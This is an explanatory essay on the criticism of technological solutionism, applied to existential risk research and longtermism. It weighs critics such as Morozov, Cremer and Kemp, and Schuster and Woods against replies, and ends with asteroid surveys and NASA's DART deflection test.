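# The charge of solutionism against existential risk research and long-term planning

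## What solutionism means

Solutionism is the habit of treating a complex social situation as a well-defined problem with a definite solution, usually a technical one. The word is nearly always a criticism, although the writer Jason Crawford uses it approvingly. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, popularized it in 2013 with a book about Silicon Valley. Critics make the same complaint, though not always using the word, about researchers who study possible catastrophes for humanity and propose ways to prevent them.

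Those researchers define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would seriously damage human well-being across the world, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, even if the survivors rebuilt within a century. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. That loss could leave people alive, for example under a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. Longtermism is the moral view that improving the long-term future is a key priority of our time. Longtermists reason that most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet, so an event that cut off the future would do far more harm than the deaths it caused directly. People can work on existential risk without being longtermists, since extinction would also kill everybody alive now.

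### The technological fix

The term "technological fix" predates "solutionism", and its inventor, Alvin Weinberg, meant it as praise. Weinberg was a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates the coinage to 1965. Weinberg made the case for the idea in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966).

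Weinberg wrote that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, and that solving it means persuading or forcing all of them to behave differently. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore asked how far engineers could turn social problems into technological ones. A fix, in his sense, either removes the social problem without changing people's attitudes or alters it so that it is easier to resolve.

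One of Weinberg's examples was the water shortage in Southern California, which for decades had been met by piping water in from elsewhere, a practice he described as stealing. The "social engineer", his name for anyone who tries to change behaviour through law, education or moral appeal, wanted people to use less water or to stay in the Midwest, where there was plenty. Weinberg proposed using large nuclear reactors to take the salt out of seawater. A city that draws on the sea takes water from nobody, so people no longer have to argue over who deserves it, and only the question of cost remains. He believed that research would eventually bring the price below ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. He had little doubt that huge plants of this kind would stand on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, but sixty years later they do not.

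A grimmer example, closer to global catastrophe, is Weinberg's suggestion that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing yet to a technological fix for war. In his view, it had made large-scale war so dangerous that leaders held back out of self-preservation, though it had made nobody more tolerant. He knew how presumptuous this sounded, and he called the resulting peace "metastable", meaning that it holds only until something disturbs it, because an aggressor still had a large advantage and the gap between rich and poor nations remained. He proposed more technology to address both weaknesses, with civil defence to reduce the aggressor's advantage and cheap nuclear energy to narrow the gap. The fix for war therefore needed further fixes to keep it safe, and was itself a weapon that could destroy much of civilisation.

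Weinberg conceded to his opponents that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and tend to replace one social problem with another. He agreed that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed only that it could give the social engineer more options and more time. But he was cautious when he wrote for social scientists and optimistic in front of engineering graduates, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018).

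In the 1966 essay, Weinberg observed that a neat technological solution often helps people focus on the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if they had not already had nuclear energy to end it. He counted this in technology's favour, but Morozov later described much the same sequence, in which the answer comes before the problem, as the central fault of solutionism.

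### Wicked problems

In 1973 two Berkeley professors, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, explained why social problems might not have solutions in the engineer's sense. Their paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called public policy problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle. The philosopher C. West Churchman had already used the phrase "wicked problems" in print in 1967. "Wicked" here means resistant to solution, not evil. According to the explainer *Wicked Problems*, so many parts of such a problem depend on one another that every attempt to solve it may create other problems. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, of which three matter most for proposals to protect humanity.

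A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. In the dispute over Californian water, for example, an engineer sees too little supply, a social engineer sees too much waste, and a third observer might blame the number of people who choose to live in a dry place. Each description implies its own remedy, and more rainfall data will not settle which is correct, because the parties disagree about what people are entitled to want.

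Planning problems also have no stopping rule. A chess game ends at checkmate, but a planner stops when the money, the time or the public's patience runs out, and somebody can always say that the work is unfinished. Weinberg had noticed this too when he asked how anyone would know that a city had been renewed or that the air was clean enough.

Finally, every attempt has lasting effects. A mathematician can discard a failed proof and start again, but a city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood cannot undo it and try something else, because the residents have gone and the shops have closed. This is especially awkward for measures against existential risk, because nobody can learn how to prevent extinction from a series of extinctions, and when a measure is tried on the whole planet, there is no second planet to compare the results with.

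Acting on a wicked problem can still be worthwhile. Rittel and Webber held that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad instead of true or false, which allows some plans to be much better than others. A wicked problem can also have tame parts. But if a problem is wicked, no one can rightly claim to have finished solving it, or to have found the one correct statement of it from which the right plan follows.

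### Presuming the problem

Morozov took the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where it was already an insult. Planners used it for the urge to build overpasses and enormous towers as monuments to what one can build, instead of designs that fit the complexities of city life, according to Bookforum's *There is no such thing as "the Internet"*. In *To Save Everything, Click Here*, excerpted in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Morozov applied the word to Silicon Valley. He argued that solutionists recast complex social situations either as neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions or as transparent processes that anyone can optimise with the right algorithm.

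Morozov credits the core idea to the design theorist Michael Dobbins. According to Dobbins, solutionism presumes the problem it is trying to solve instead of investigating it, and reaches "for the answer before the questions have been fully asked". Morozov insists that this makes his charge different from the two older ideas. He argues not only that technological fixes suit wicked problems badly, but also that some of what solutionists set out to cure is not a problem at all. In his view, inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity in politics or everyday life are often "virtues in disguise", so successfully removing them does harm.

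A remedy can therefore succeed and still be solutionist. Morozov's main illustration is online education. Start-ups such as Coursera were offering courses to hundreds of thousands of students who never met an instructor and whose grades were the average of marks from five random peers. If education means the transfer of facts, such courses might well provide it very cheaply. But Morozov thinks education means learning to think critically, and he cites Adam Falk, then president of Williams College, who said research at the college had found that personal contact with professors was the best predictor of students' intellectual success. The courses could meet every target their designers had set and still fail to do what universities exist to do. Morozov also worries that administrators who are short of money will prefer whatever produces the most graduates per dollar, and that the cheap fix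 can therefore draw support away from slower and more demanding reforms.

Morozov names climate change among the problems that are important and demand immediate action, but he denies that urgency alone makes a clean technological solution legitimate. He also admits that many of his objections fit the three types that the social theorist Albert Hirschman identified in conservative attacks on reform: that the reform will make matters worse, that it will achieve nothing, or that it will endanger some earlier gain. These are predictions about consequences, so people can check them against evidence. The complaint about presumed problems is harder to check, because almost any plan leaves something out, and a critic who says only that the situation is "more complex" has not yet shown a fault. When Morozov criticizes online courses, he names what the designers left out and gives a reason to think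 that it matters, and critics who charge any other plan with solutionism should do the same.

Computer scientists have since turned the charge on their own field. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) lists a "solutionism trap" among five mistakes that researchers make when they try to build fair software. Researchers fall into it when they overlook the possibility that the best solution does not involve technology. They could easily make this mistake with the software that courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such program wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. A team that sets out to correct the formula has skipped the question of whether courts should use a score at all.

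Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, showed that a solutionist remedy need not be a technology. In his introduction to the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), he defines technological solutionism as the expectation that technology can solve all social problems. That belief is cruder than the one Morozov attacks, since a person can accept that many problems have no technical solution and still misdescribe the problem they are working on. Green then writes that when companies and universities began to lose faith in technology as the answer, many turned to ethics instead. They published principles and toolkits, ran training courses, and treated these as the solution, a response Green calls "ethical solutionism". A 2019 analysis he cites counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which largely agreed with one another, but the ethics boards inside companies had no power to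 veto a project. Principles, like laws and treaties, are not technologies, so a plan made up entirely of institutions can also be open to the charge of solutionism.

Green's account of the Asilomar conference shows why it matters who states a problem. In the 1970s, biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California to discuss its dangers. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the scientists redefined what was left as a technical matter that only biologists could credibly discuss. Many people remember the conference as an act of unusual self-restraint. Green thinks self-interest explains it better, but under either explanation the scientists who stated the problem also decided who was competent to answer it.

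### When a technological fix works

Some technological fixes plainly do work, and a critic needs a way to tell them from the rest. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University offered one in *Nature* in December 2008. Their three rules, in slightly plainer words, are these:

1. The technology must itself embody most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution.
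2. People must be able to judge the effects by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson drew the rules from a contrast between vaccination and the teaching of reading, which ASU News describes in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Both matter greatly to society and have long been researched. A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even within what Sarewitz and Nelson call America's "notoriously dysfunctional health care system". No comparable object teaches a child to read. Knowledge about how to teach reading has to pass through teacher training, incentives, school organisation and public policy, and it can go wrong at every stage. As Hill summarises it in *Three rules for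 technological fixes*, vaccines work everywhere, while the best way to teach reading depends heavily on where one is teaching.

The clear benefit of vaccines also makes it easier for doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators to cooperate, because they can all see whether a disease is declining. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition since their earliest use, but Sarewitz and Nelson argued that this opposition had not stopped their long-term advance, partly because their effectiveness is hard to dispute. Reading instruction has no similarly clear results to settle disputes. No method has stayed dominant, and there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective, even over a century.

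The first vaccine is more than two hundred years old and came from practical trial and folk wisdom, with little help from basic research. It gave later researchers a definite technical core to improve. By contrast, the lecture slides *The uneven evolution of human know how* describe education as a technology "with a weak core", and tight routines often make its practitioners perform worse.

When a proposal breaks the rules, the authors say that its backers should stop promising early results and should describe the work as basic research that could succeed only in the long run and has a significant chance of failing. They do not say that governments should refuse to fund it.

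The rules guide judgement but can mislead. According to Hill, Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and concluded that research money would do more good in air capture (using machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere) than in low-emission energy sources. Solar panels have since become cheap and common, while air capture remains small-scale and expensive.

The three rules also leave Morozov's question open, because they test whether a remedy will work and take the statement of the problem as given. Weinberg's essay takes an example from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that a safer car will reduce traffic deaths faster, and probably more surely, than a campaign to make people drive carefully. The safer car does well on all three rules. The protection is in the vehicle, anyone can count the deaths, and engineers have a standard machine to improve. A city planner who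 thinks the problem is how much people have to drive could accept all of this and still say that the engineers had worked on the wrong problem.

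## The charge against existential risk research, and the general replies

Several scholars think that existential risk researchers, like the engineers who made cars safer, have worked on the wrong problem. They have other complaints too, and can make them without Morozov's term, "solutionism". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), the most detailed critique from inside the field, never uses the term. Nor does *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of Schuster and Woods's book *Calamity Theory* (2021), though a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, contains the phrase "quick top-down techno-fixes". Joshua Schuster, who studies American literature, comes closest to Morozov in *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for CAPAS, a research centre in Heidelberg. He writes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper founded the field, is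 biased towards spectacular disasters "with remedies of technological salvation".

Between them, these critics make five claims: that researchers misdescribe the problem, that they prefer technical remedies to political ones, that they treat risks as solvable once and for all, that their remedies add danger or fail to address the causes, and that the wrong people are deciding. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other four, and each has its own reply.

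### Misdescribing the problem

The definition of existential risk as extinction or a drastic loss of potential comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper. He later tied that potential to "technological maturity", meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years but invented nothing important, this would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

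Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind the definition the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the view that exploring forms of life beyond the human has value), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, counting everyone who could ever exist) and a strong form of longtermism. They argue that few people hold even one of these views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Neither survey covered the general public, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many people would agree with transhumanists if asked, and that an unpopular view may be correct. But they argue that a whole field should not rest on one unusual view when so much about morality is uncertain.

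Schuster and Woods attack the same definition for what it excludes. Bostrom classed genocide as a local risk, since it destroys one people and leaves the species alive. He described even the worst catastrophes of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he published a graph of world population and remarked that the world wars and the Holocaust barely show up on it. Schuster and Woods reply that people who commit genocide want to permanently end some ways of being human, which would meet Bostrom's test of a permanent loss of potential. They also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse and forced relocation that others now fear from climate change.

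The name a researcher gives a problem also affects how neglected it looks. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of an academic database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". Schuster and Woods ran a similar search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide.

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) make the harshest version of the claim in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*. They ask whose world is supposed to end, and conclude that popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophe is motivated by "the task of securing white futures". One of their examples shows how easily such claims about motives go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had calculated how long 100 survivors of a global disaster might take to rebuild, and had suggested stocking refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence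 farmers, who already know how to live without industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he "quite literally" proposed to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson, in *Bizarre Accusations*, protests that they based this on a single passage from a book chapter. One can fairly object that his suggestion treats living peoples as a store of survival skills, but it is not a proposal to enslave them.

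A defender of the field can say that a narrow definition is only a choice of topic. A scholar can study extinction without saying that genocide matters less, and Schuster and Woods grant that a particular genocide may not immediately imperil humanity as a whole. This reply is not enough, because Bostrom used his definition to rank topics as well as to sort them, and he warned against spending scarce money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

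Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone knows enough to do this ranking. A researcher who calls one catastrophe existential and another merely global has to know which of them would permanently change the course of history, and economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, given the ways societies are already vulnerable, than whether it could kill everybody by itself. Climate change looks more important under their question, because it can worsen other dangers even if it doesn't cause extinction directly.

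But Cremer and Kemp also think most people would agree that extinction should be avoided, whatever else they value. So their objection is strong against research that aims to protect humanity's "potential" but much weaker against research on how to prevent extinction. They recommend that scholars study the two separately.

### Preferring technical remedies to political ones

Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess that natural hazards carry at most a 0.05% chance of human extinction per century. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with most of that risk coming from human activities, including the development of new technologies. Cremer and Kemp ask why, if technology is the main danger, researchers so rarely discuss how to stop developing it. Ord's recommendations on AI, the risk he considers largest, favour research into systems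 that share human values. Cremer and Kemp would have liked to see moratoria, transparency measures or surveys of citizens.

The field's usual alternative to a ban is "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody has shown how to tell, years or decades ahead, which future technologies will be risky. They add that adjusting the pace of many interlinked technologies worldwide sounds harder than banning a few of them.

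They suspect that the preference comes from technological determinism, the assumption that whatever can be invented eventually will be. Their counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War the United States tried to extend the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and it seems to have curtailed further research. This example shows that states can give up a military technology. But changing the weather had never been a decisive weapon, so it is weak evidence that states would give up something that promised enormous profits or a clear military advantage.

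Cremer and Kemp note in a footnote that existential risk researchers who work on biology are often willing to stop or delay dangerous research, which complicates the charge. They suggest that this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian future, while gain-of-function experiments (which can make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly) are not. The other explanation is that a ban is easier to achieve in biology. They have seen no convincing argument for that, but they have not ruled it out.

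Schuster and Woods concede even more. They write that many researchers in the field have concentrated their advocacy on global governance and scientific collaboration, which are political remedies. They object that the field doesn't challenge capitalism, whose constant demand for growth they regard as an existential danger in itself, and that it supports nuclear disarmament without calling to defund the military. "Too technical" is a poor description of this disagreement, because they want the field to pursue a different politics.

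The description better fits the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who have proposed "moral bioenhancement", the use of biological means to make people behave better. According to Schuster and Woods, Persson and Savulescu suggested that men in particular should be subject to it. Unlike Weinberg's fixes, moral bioenhancement would change people's attitudes by technical means. Schuster and Woods contrast it with the feminist work of achieving gender justice through informed and noncoercive relations.

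A few famous authors cannot show what a whole field prefers. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2025), Florian Jehn and colleagues took a broader sample of 3,437 documents in the open database OpenAlex that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two papers as similar when they cite many of the same works, and found ten clusters. Some match familiar dangers such as AI, climate change and pandemics, while others deal with the field's concepts or extend into economics, agriculture and psychology.

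These results are evidence against the view that the field is concerned only with machines, but they do not settle whether its remedies lean towards technology. Shared references indicate a paper's topic but not its recommendations. A paper on AI may recommend a treaty, and a paper on agriculture may recommend a factory that makes food from natural gas. Testing the charge properly would require reading a random sample of these documents and counting the remedies in each.

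### Solving risk once and for all

Schuster and Woods draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt for their most serious accusation. She wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself", and she called the concentration camps the laboratories where they tested it. Schuster and Woods infer that no political or technological system can permanently prevent such violence, because people will always be dangerous to one another and there is no human existence without politics. They claim that attempts to "solve" existential risks once and for all, and to impose a controllable definition of the human, are "precisely the origin of genocidal logics". Like Arendt, they would rather build durable public institutions and accept that some danger will remain.

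But Arendt was describing regimes that set out to remake people by terror. A government that stockpiles vaccines wants to end one danger, and it can do that without abolishing politics or redefining the human being. The comparison has more force against people who want to change human nature, and Bostrom hopes that humanity will one day give way to something posthuman. But the transhumanists whom Schuster and Woods quote say that individuals should choose their own enhancements. Schuster and Woods answer that "widely available" does not mean free, universal or consensual. That is a good reason to worry about transhumanism, but it does not show that reducing risk leads to genocide.

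Much of the field's work also does not claim to solve the problem once and for all. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection into three layers: prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does become global. Humanity dies out only if every layer fails, so the overall risk is the product of the three chances of failure.

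Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance this century that someone releases an engineered virus, a 50% chance that health authorities then fail to contain it, and a 20% chance that an uncontained outbreak kills everyone. The risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. Now suppose that better laboratory security, faster vaccines and well-stocked refuges each halve one of these chances. The risk falls to 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.125%. Together the three measures remove seven-eighths of the risk, so people can support them without claiming that any one is sufficient.

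The calculation is correct only if the second figure is the chance that containment fails once somebody has released the virus, and the third is the chance that everyone dies once containment has failed. A single cause can also damage all the layers together. A large war would make a deliberate release more likely, disrupt vaccine factories and cut off the refuges. The risk also never reaches zero. If it stayed at 0.125% per century, the chance of extinction over a hundred centuries would be about 12%, compared with about 63% at 1% per century. Somebody therefore always has to keep the layers working, which is close to what Rittel and Webber meant when they said that planning has no stopping rule.

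Layered defence is therefore a good reply to the criticism that an individual proposal is incomplete, but not to criticism of the hope that humanity will one day be safe for good. Some researchers do hold that hope. Ord, for example, calls for "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.

Bostrom wanted to get things right in advance because no one can learn by trial and error how to prevent extinction. He argued that we may have only one chance with some dangers, especially very powerful new weapons and technologies. Schuster and Woods object that this assumes a doomsday weapon or a fully formed AI that works "as if overnight". They would aim to turn a potential existential disaster into a "mere" catastrophe, so that people have time to learn and more than one chance to act.

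Bostrom is right about the final event, and Schuster and Woods may be right about the years that lead up to it. People can learn a good deal about how to stop a worse pandemic from one that kills one person in a thousand, but they can't learn this way from a danger that gives no warning. Whether a particular technology will give warning is a factual question that neither side can answer in general. The two sides are also closer than they sound, because keeping a disaster survivable so that people can recover from it is what Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg mean by response and resilience.

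Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and industry, accepts the label "solutionist", which others reject. In *Why I'm a Proud Solutionist* (2021), he places solutionism between complacency, or ignoring problems, and defeatism, or giving up on them. One of his examples is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Crookes was alarmed but thought the problem could be solved. Within about fifteen years, a German factory was producing synthetic ammonia.

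Crawford and Morozov mean different things by "solutionism". Crawford agrees that technology can't fix everything, and he doesn't assume that a solution must take any particular form. A solutionist in his sense could support a moratorium or a treaty. Morozov complains that solutionists never asked whether they had the right problem, and a solutionist in Crawford's sense could still make that mistake. Crookes did have the right problem, or enough of it, because wheat needs nitrogen regardless of anyone's politics. But Crawford still assumes that problems can be solved, and if protecting humanity is a wicked problem, nobody will ever solve it once and for all, the way Crookes's successors solved ammonia synthesis.

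### Remedies that add danger or leave the cause alone

Climate scientists and disaster researchers now commonly count the response to a hazard as one of the sources of risk, alongside the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. Cremer and Kemp say existential risk researchers largely ignore this "response risk". A summary in the later book version of *Democratising Risk* warns that the field could recommend responses that are "net harmful to humanity".

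Cremer and Kemp worry most about emergency powers. The larger the threat, the easier it is for a government to justify suspending ordinary law, and no threat is larger than extinction. They call this response the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and it allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions. Cremer and Kemp believe that fear of nuclear war made the country less open and less democratic without necessarily making it safer.

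They see the beginnings of this in Bostrom's work. In 2002 he argued that if a country decided to develop a technology that could end all life, other countries should treat the decision as an act of aggression and might have to strike first. He has since discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from destroying civilisation. *Apocalypse from Below*, an article on the politics of the end of the world, lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among thinkers who suggest that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis.

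The evidence that such responses do harm varies in quality. Cremer and Kemp cite one study of natural disasters, which found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. But governments may use these powers when they expect many deaths or when their ordinary services are already failing, and in those cases the powers would be correlated with deaths without causing them. The nuclear example has no comparison case, since nobody knows what would have happened if Congress had kept control of the weapons.

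The larger gap in the argument is that Cremer and Kemp say they will not compare the techno-utopian approach with any alternative, yet they judge its response risk to be especially high. The measures they prefer also have risks. A ban on a technology needs inspectors with real powers, and it may drive the work into secret laboratories and deprive people of the technology's benefits. Response risk is a good reason to compare remedies, but it does not favour prohibition over research until somebody has made the comparison.

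The other half of the claim is that the remedies do not address causes. According to Cremer and Kemp, researchers in the techno-utopian tradition tend to treat hazards as if they arose naturally from technical progress, and so pay little attention to the people who produce them. They point to arms industries, large technology companies and powerful states, which are also the institutions most likely to run any surveillance system meant to protect everyone else. A system that watches for lone terrorists would then miss these institutions, the main source of danger, and make them more powerful.

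That objection is serious when a remedy protects the people who cause the problem or gives them an excuse to carry on, but much less so when the remedy just works at a later stage. Filters and ventilation that keep a virus from spreading through a building save lives, even though they do nothing about how the virus got out. Cremer and Kemp seem to accept this, since they ask why humanity could not develop technology against asteroids and supervolcanoes while giving up more dangerous inventions. So they object to particular technologies and the institutions that build them.

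### Who decides

Most existential risk researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding has come from a few very rich people. Cremer and Kemp calculated in December 2021 that Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In their bibliometric review, Jehn and colleagues found that most of the research comes from the United States and Britain, that men greatly outnumber women among its authors, and that a small group writes many of the papers.

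This matters more because the researchers have an audience in politics. Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work when he was prime minister, and a report by the UN secretary-general took up the idea of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp argue that people who will have to live with a risk should help decide whether it is worth taking. They want citizens' assemblies to examine policies before governments adopt them, and they want the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds.

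In *Existential Security: Safeguarding Humanity or Globalising Power?* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry raise the same worry about framing humanity's survival as a security matter. Someone then has to act in humanity's name, and whoever does so may gain power over people who never chose them.

Cremer and Kemp also believe that democracies make better decisions. They rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to argue that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. In that model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer and differs only in how they search for it. But Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about what a good future would be, and the model does not show how to settle that disagreement. Their more practical argument, which does not depend on the model,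 is that voters are unlikely to approve a plan that would kill many of them, so a vote is a useful check on extreme proposals.

Existential risk researchers can fairly reply that their critics also propose solutions. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse, Kemp traces the danger to societies in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling resources and weapons. He proposes spreading power more evenly through citizens' assemblies and juries, and a cap on personal wealth. Schuster and Woods think the only way to truly reduce existential risk may be to "convince everyone to share the planet". They admit that the political form this would take has yet to be invented, but suggest it could be "a kind of planetary government".

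These proposals need to pass the same tests as a technical one. Persuading everybody on Earth to share a common outlook would be social engineering, in Weinberg's sense, on the largest possible scale. Governments would have to enforce a cap on wealth against the people best able to resist it. A planetary government could become the worldwide tyranny that existential risk researchers fear, and it would be harder to correct than a bad national government because people would have nowhere to escape to.

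The critics have one good answer, which is that an assembly does not commit anyone to a fixed statement of the problem. Its members can hear from people who see the problem differently, change the question and return to it in ten years, and a wicked problem calls for that flexibility. But this depends on how the assembly works. If the organisers set the agenda beforehand, as the scientists did at Asilomar, the members will be choosing between answers to a question that someone else set.

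Cremer and Kemp got some experience of who sets the terms of debate when they tried to publish their paper. They sent drafts to more than twenty reviewers, choosing about half as likely sceptics, and released the twenty-eighth version. By their account, many reviewers in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good and provides much of the field's money) took the arguments on their merits and improved them. Others accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some tried to prevent publication, often senior scholars who feared that criticism of the movement's leading figures would cost people their funding. Cremer and Kemp said that they did not know whether this fear was justified, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

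This is one side's account of private conversations. The public response was friendlier. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, wrote that he was pained to hear of their treatment, and invited people who wanted to write in-depth criticism of longtermism or its practical implications to apply to him for funding. The offer was generous, but critics would still have to ask a leading longtermist for money.

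The paper has since become part of the literature it criticised. It was made into a chapter in a book on global risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of the possible causes and likelihood of extinction, reports Cremer and Kemp's objections to Bostrom's idea of a desirable future and their warning that fear of extinction could be used to justify extreme measures.

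## Deflecting asteroids

Protecting Earth from asteroids is the field's easiest proposal to defend. People can support it without sharing Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future, and even Cremer and Kemp consider asteroids a danger that humanity could reasonably develop technology against. Most of the protection so far has come from observing asteroids with telescopes, which has lowered the estimated risk without deflecting any.

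### What surveys do to the risk

An asteroid about 10 km wide struck Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs, except the ancestors of birds. One between 1 and 10 km wide would probably leave survivors, but NASA estimated in 1992 that it could kill a quarter of humanity.

Such impacts are rare. Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* (2021) gives a formula that implies about 1,150 near-Earth objects more than 1 km wide, each with a chance of roughly 1.6 in a billion of hitting Earth in any given year. Multiplying the two gives one impact every 540,000 years or so, or about 1 in 5,400 per century. (The article's own table has one every 2,000 years, which its formula does not support.) Ord's figure for bodies of 1 to 10 km in an average century is almost the same, about 1 in 5,000, according to Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*

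But the risk in a particular century can differ from the average. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and worked out its orbit, they can usually tell whether it will hit Earth in the next hundred years. If none of the known asteroids will hit, the remaining risk comes from those not yet found. By the time Ord wrote, surveys had found over 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km wide, and he estimated the risk for the next century at 1 in 120,000. For asteroids over 10 km, his estimate was 1 in 150 million for the next century, compared with 1 in 1.5 million for an average one.

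NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids over 1 km and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered. If the missing 5.4% are as likely to hit as the others, the risk is about 1 in 92,000 per century, slightly higher than Ord's figure. Newberry's suggestion that astronomers might already have found them all now looks a little optimistic. The missing asteroids are probably among the smaller ones, though, because those are harder to see.

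Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth* describes a study by Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues of the orbits of large near-Earth asteroids over the next thousand years. The most worrying, the 1.3 km wide 1994 PC1, has a 0.00151% chance of even coming closer than the Moon.

Surveys are less complete for smaller asteroids. NASA counts 11,373 known asteroids over 140 metres and expects about 14,000 more, so surveys have found fewer than half. An asteroid of this size could destroy a city, though not a civilisation. NASA's next survey telescope, NEO Surveyor, should find many of the rest. In 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) told the United Nations that the telescope's launch was planned for autumn 2027. Comets are harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can barely see them. Newberry estimates that the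 risk of a catastrophic comet impact is about the same as the risk from the remaining large asteroids.

### The DART test

If a survey finds an asteroid on course for Earth, people must either deflect it or evacuate the area it would hit. The simplest way to deflect it is with a kinetic impactor, a spacecraft that rams the asteroid and slightly changes its speed. A change of one centimetre per second adds up to about 3,000 km over ten years, roughly half the Earth's radius, and orbital geometry usually makes the shift larger. The same push a month before impact would have almost no effect, so deflection depends on early detection.

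NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). The spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, at about 14,000 miles per hour. Neither body threatened Earth. NASA chose a pair because a push on a lone asteroid would have changed its path around the Sun too little to measure quickly. Dimorphos circled Didymos about every twelve hours. The pair dims when one body passes in front of the other, so astronomers could time the orbit from the ground before and after the crash.

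NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change in Dimorphos's orbital period for the DART impact to count as a success. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu, Scheirich et al., 2023) reports that the period became 33 minutes shorter, give or take one minute. That margin is three standard deviations, so the true value is very unlikely to lie outside it. Later observations narrowed the figure to 33.240 minutes, give or take about 1.5 seconds, according to *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026).

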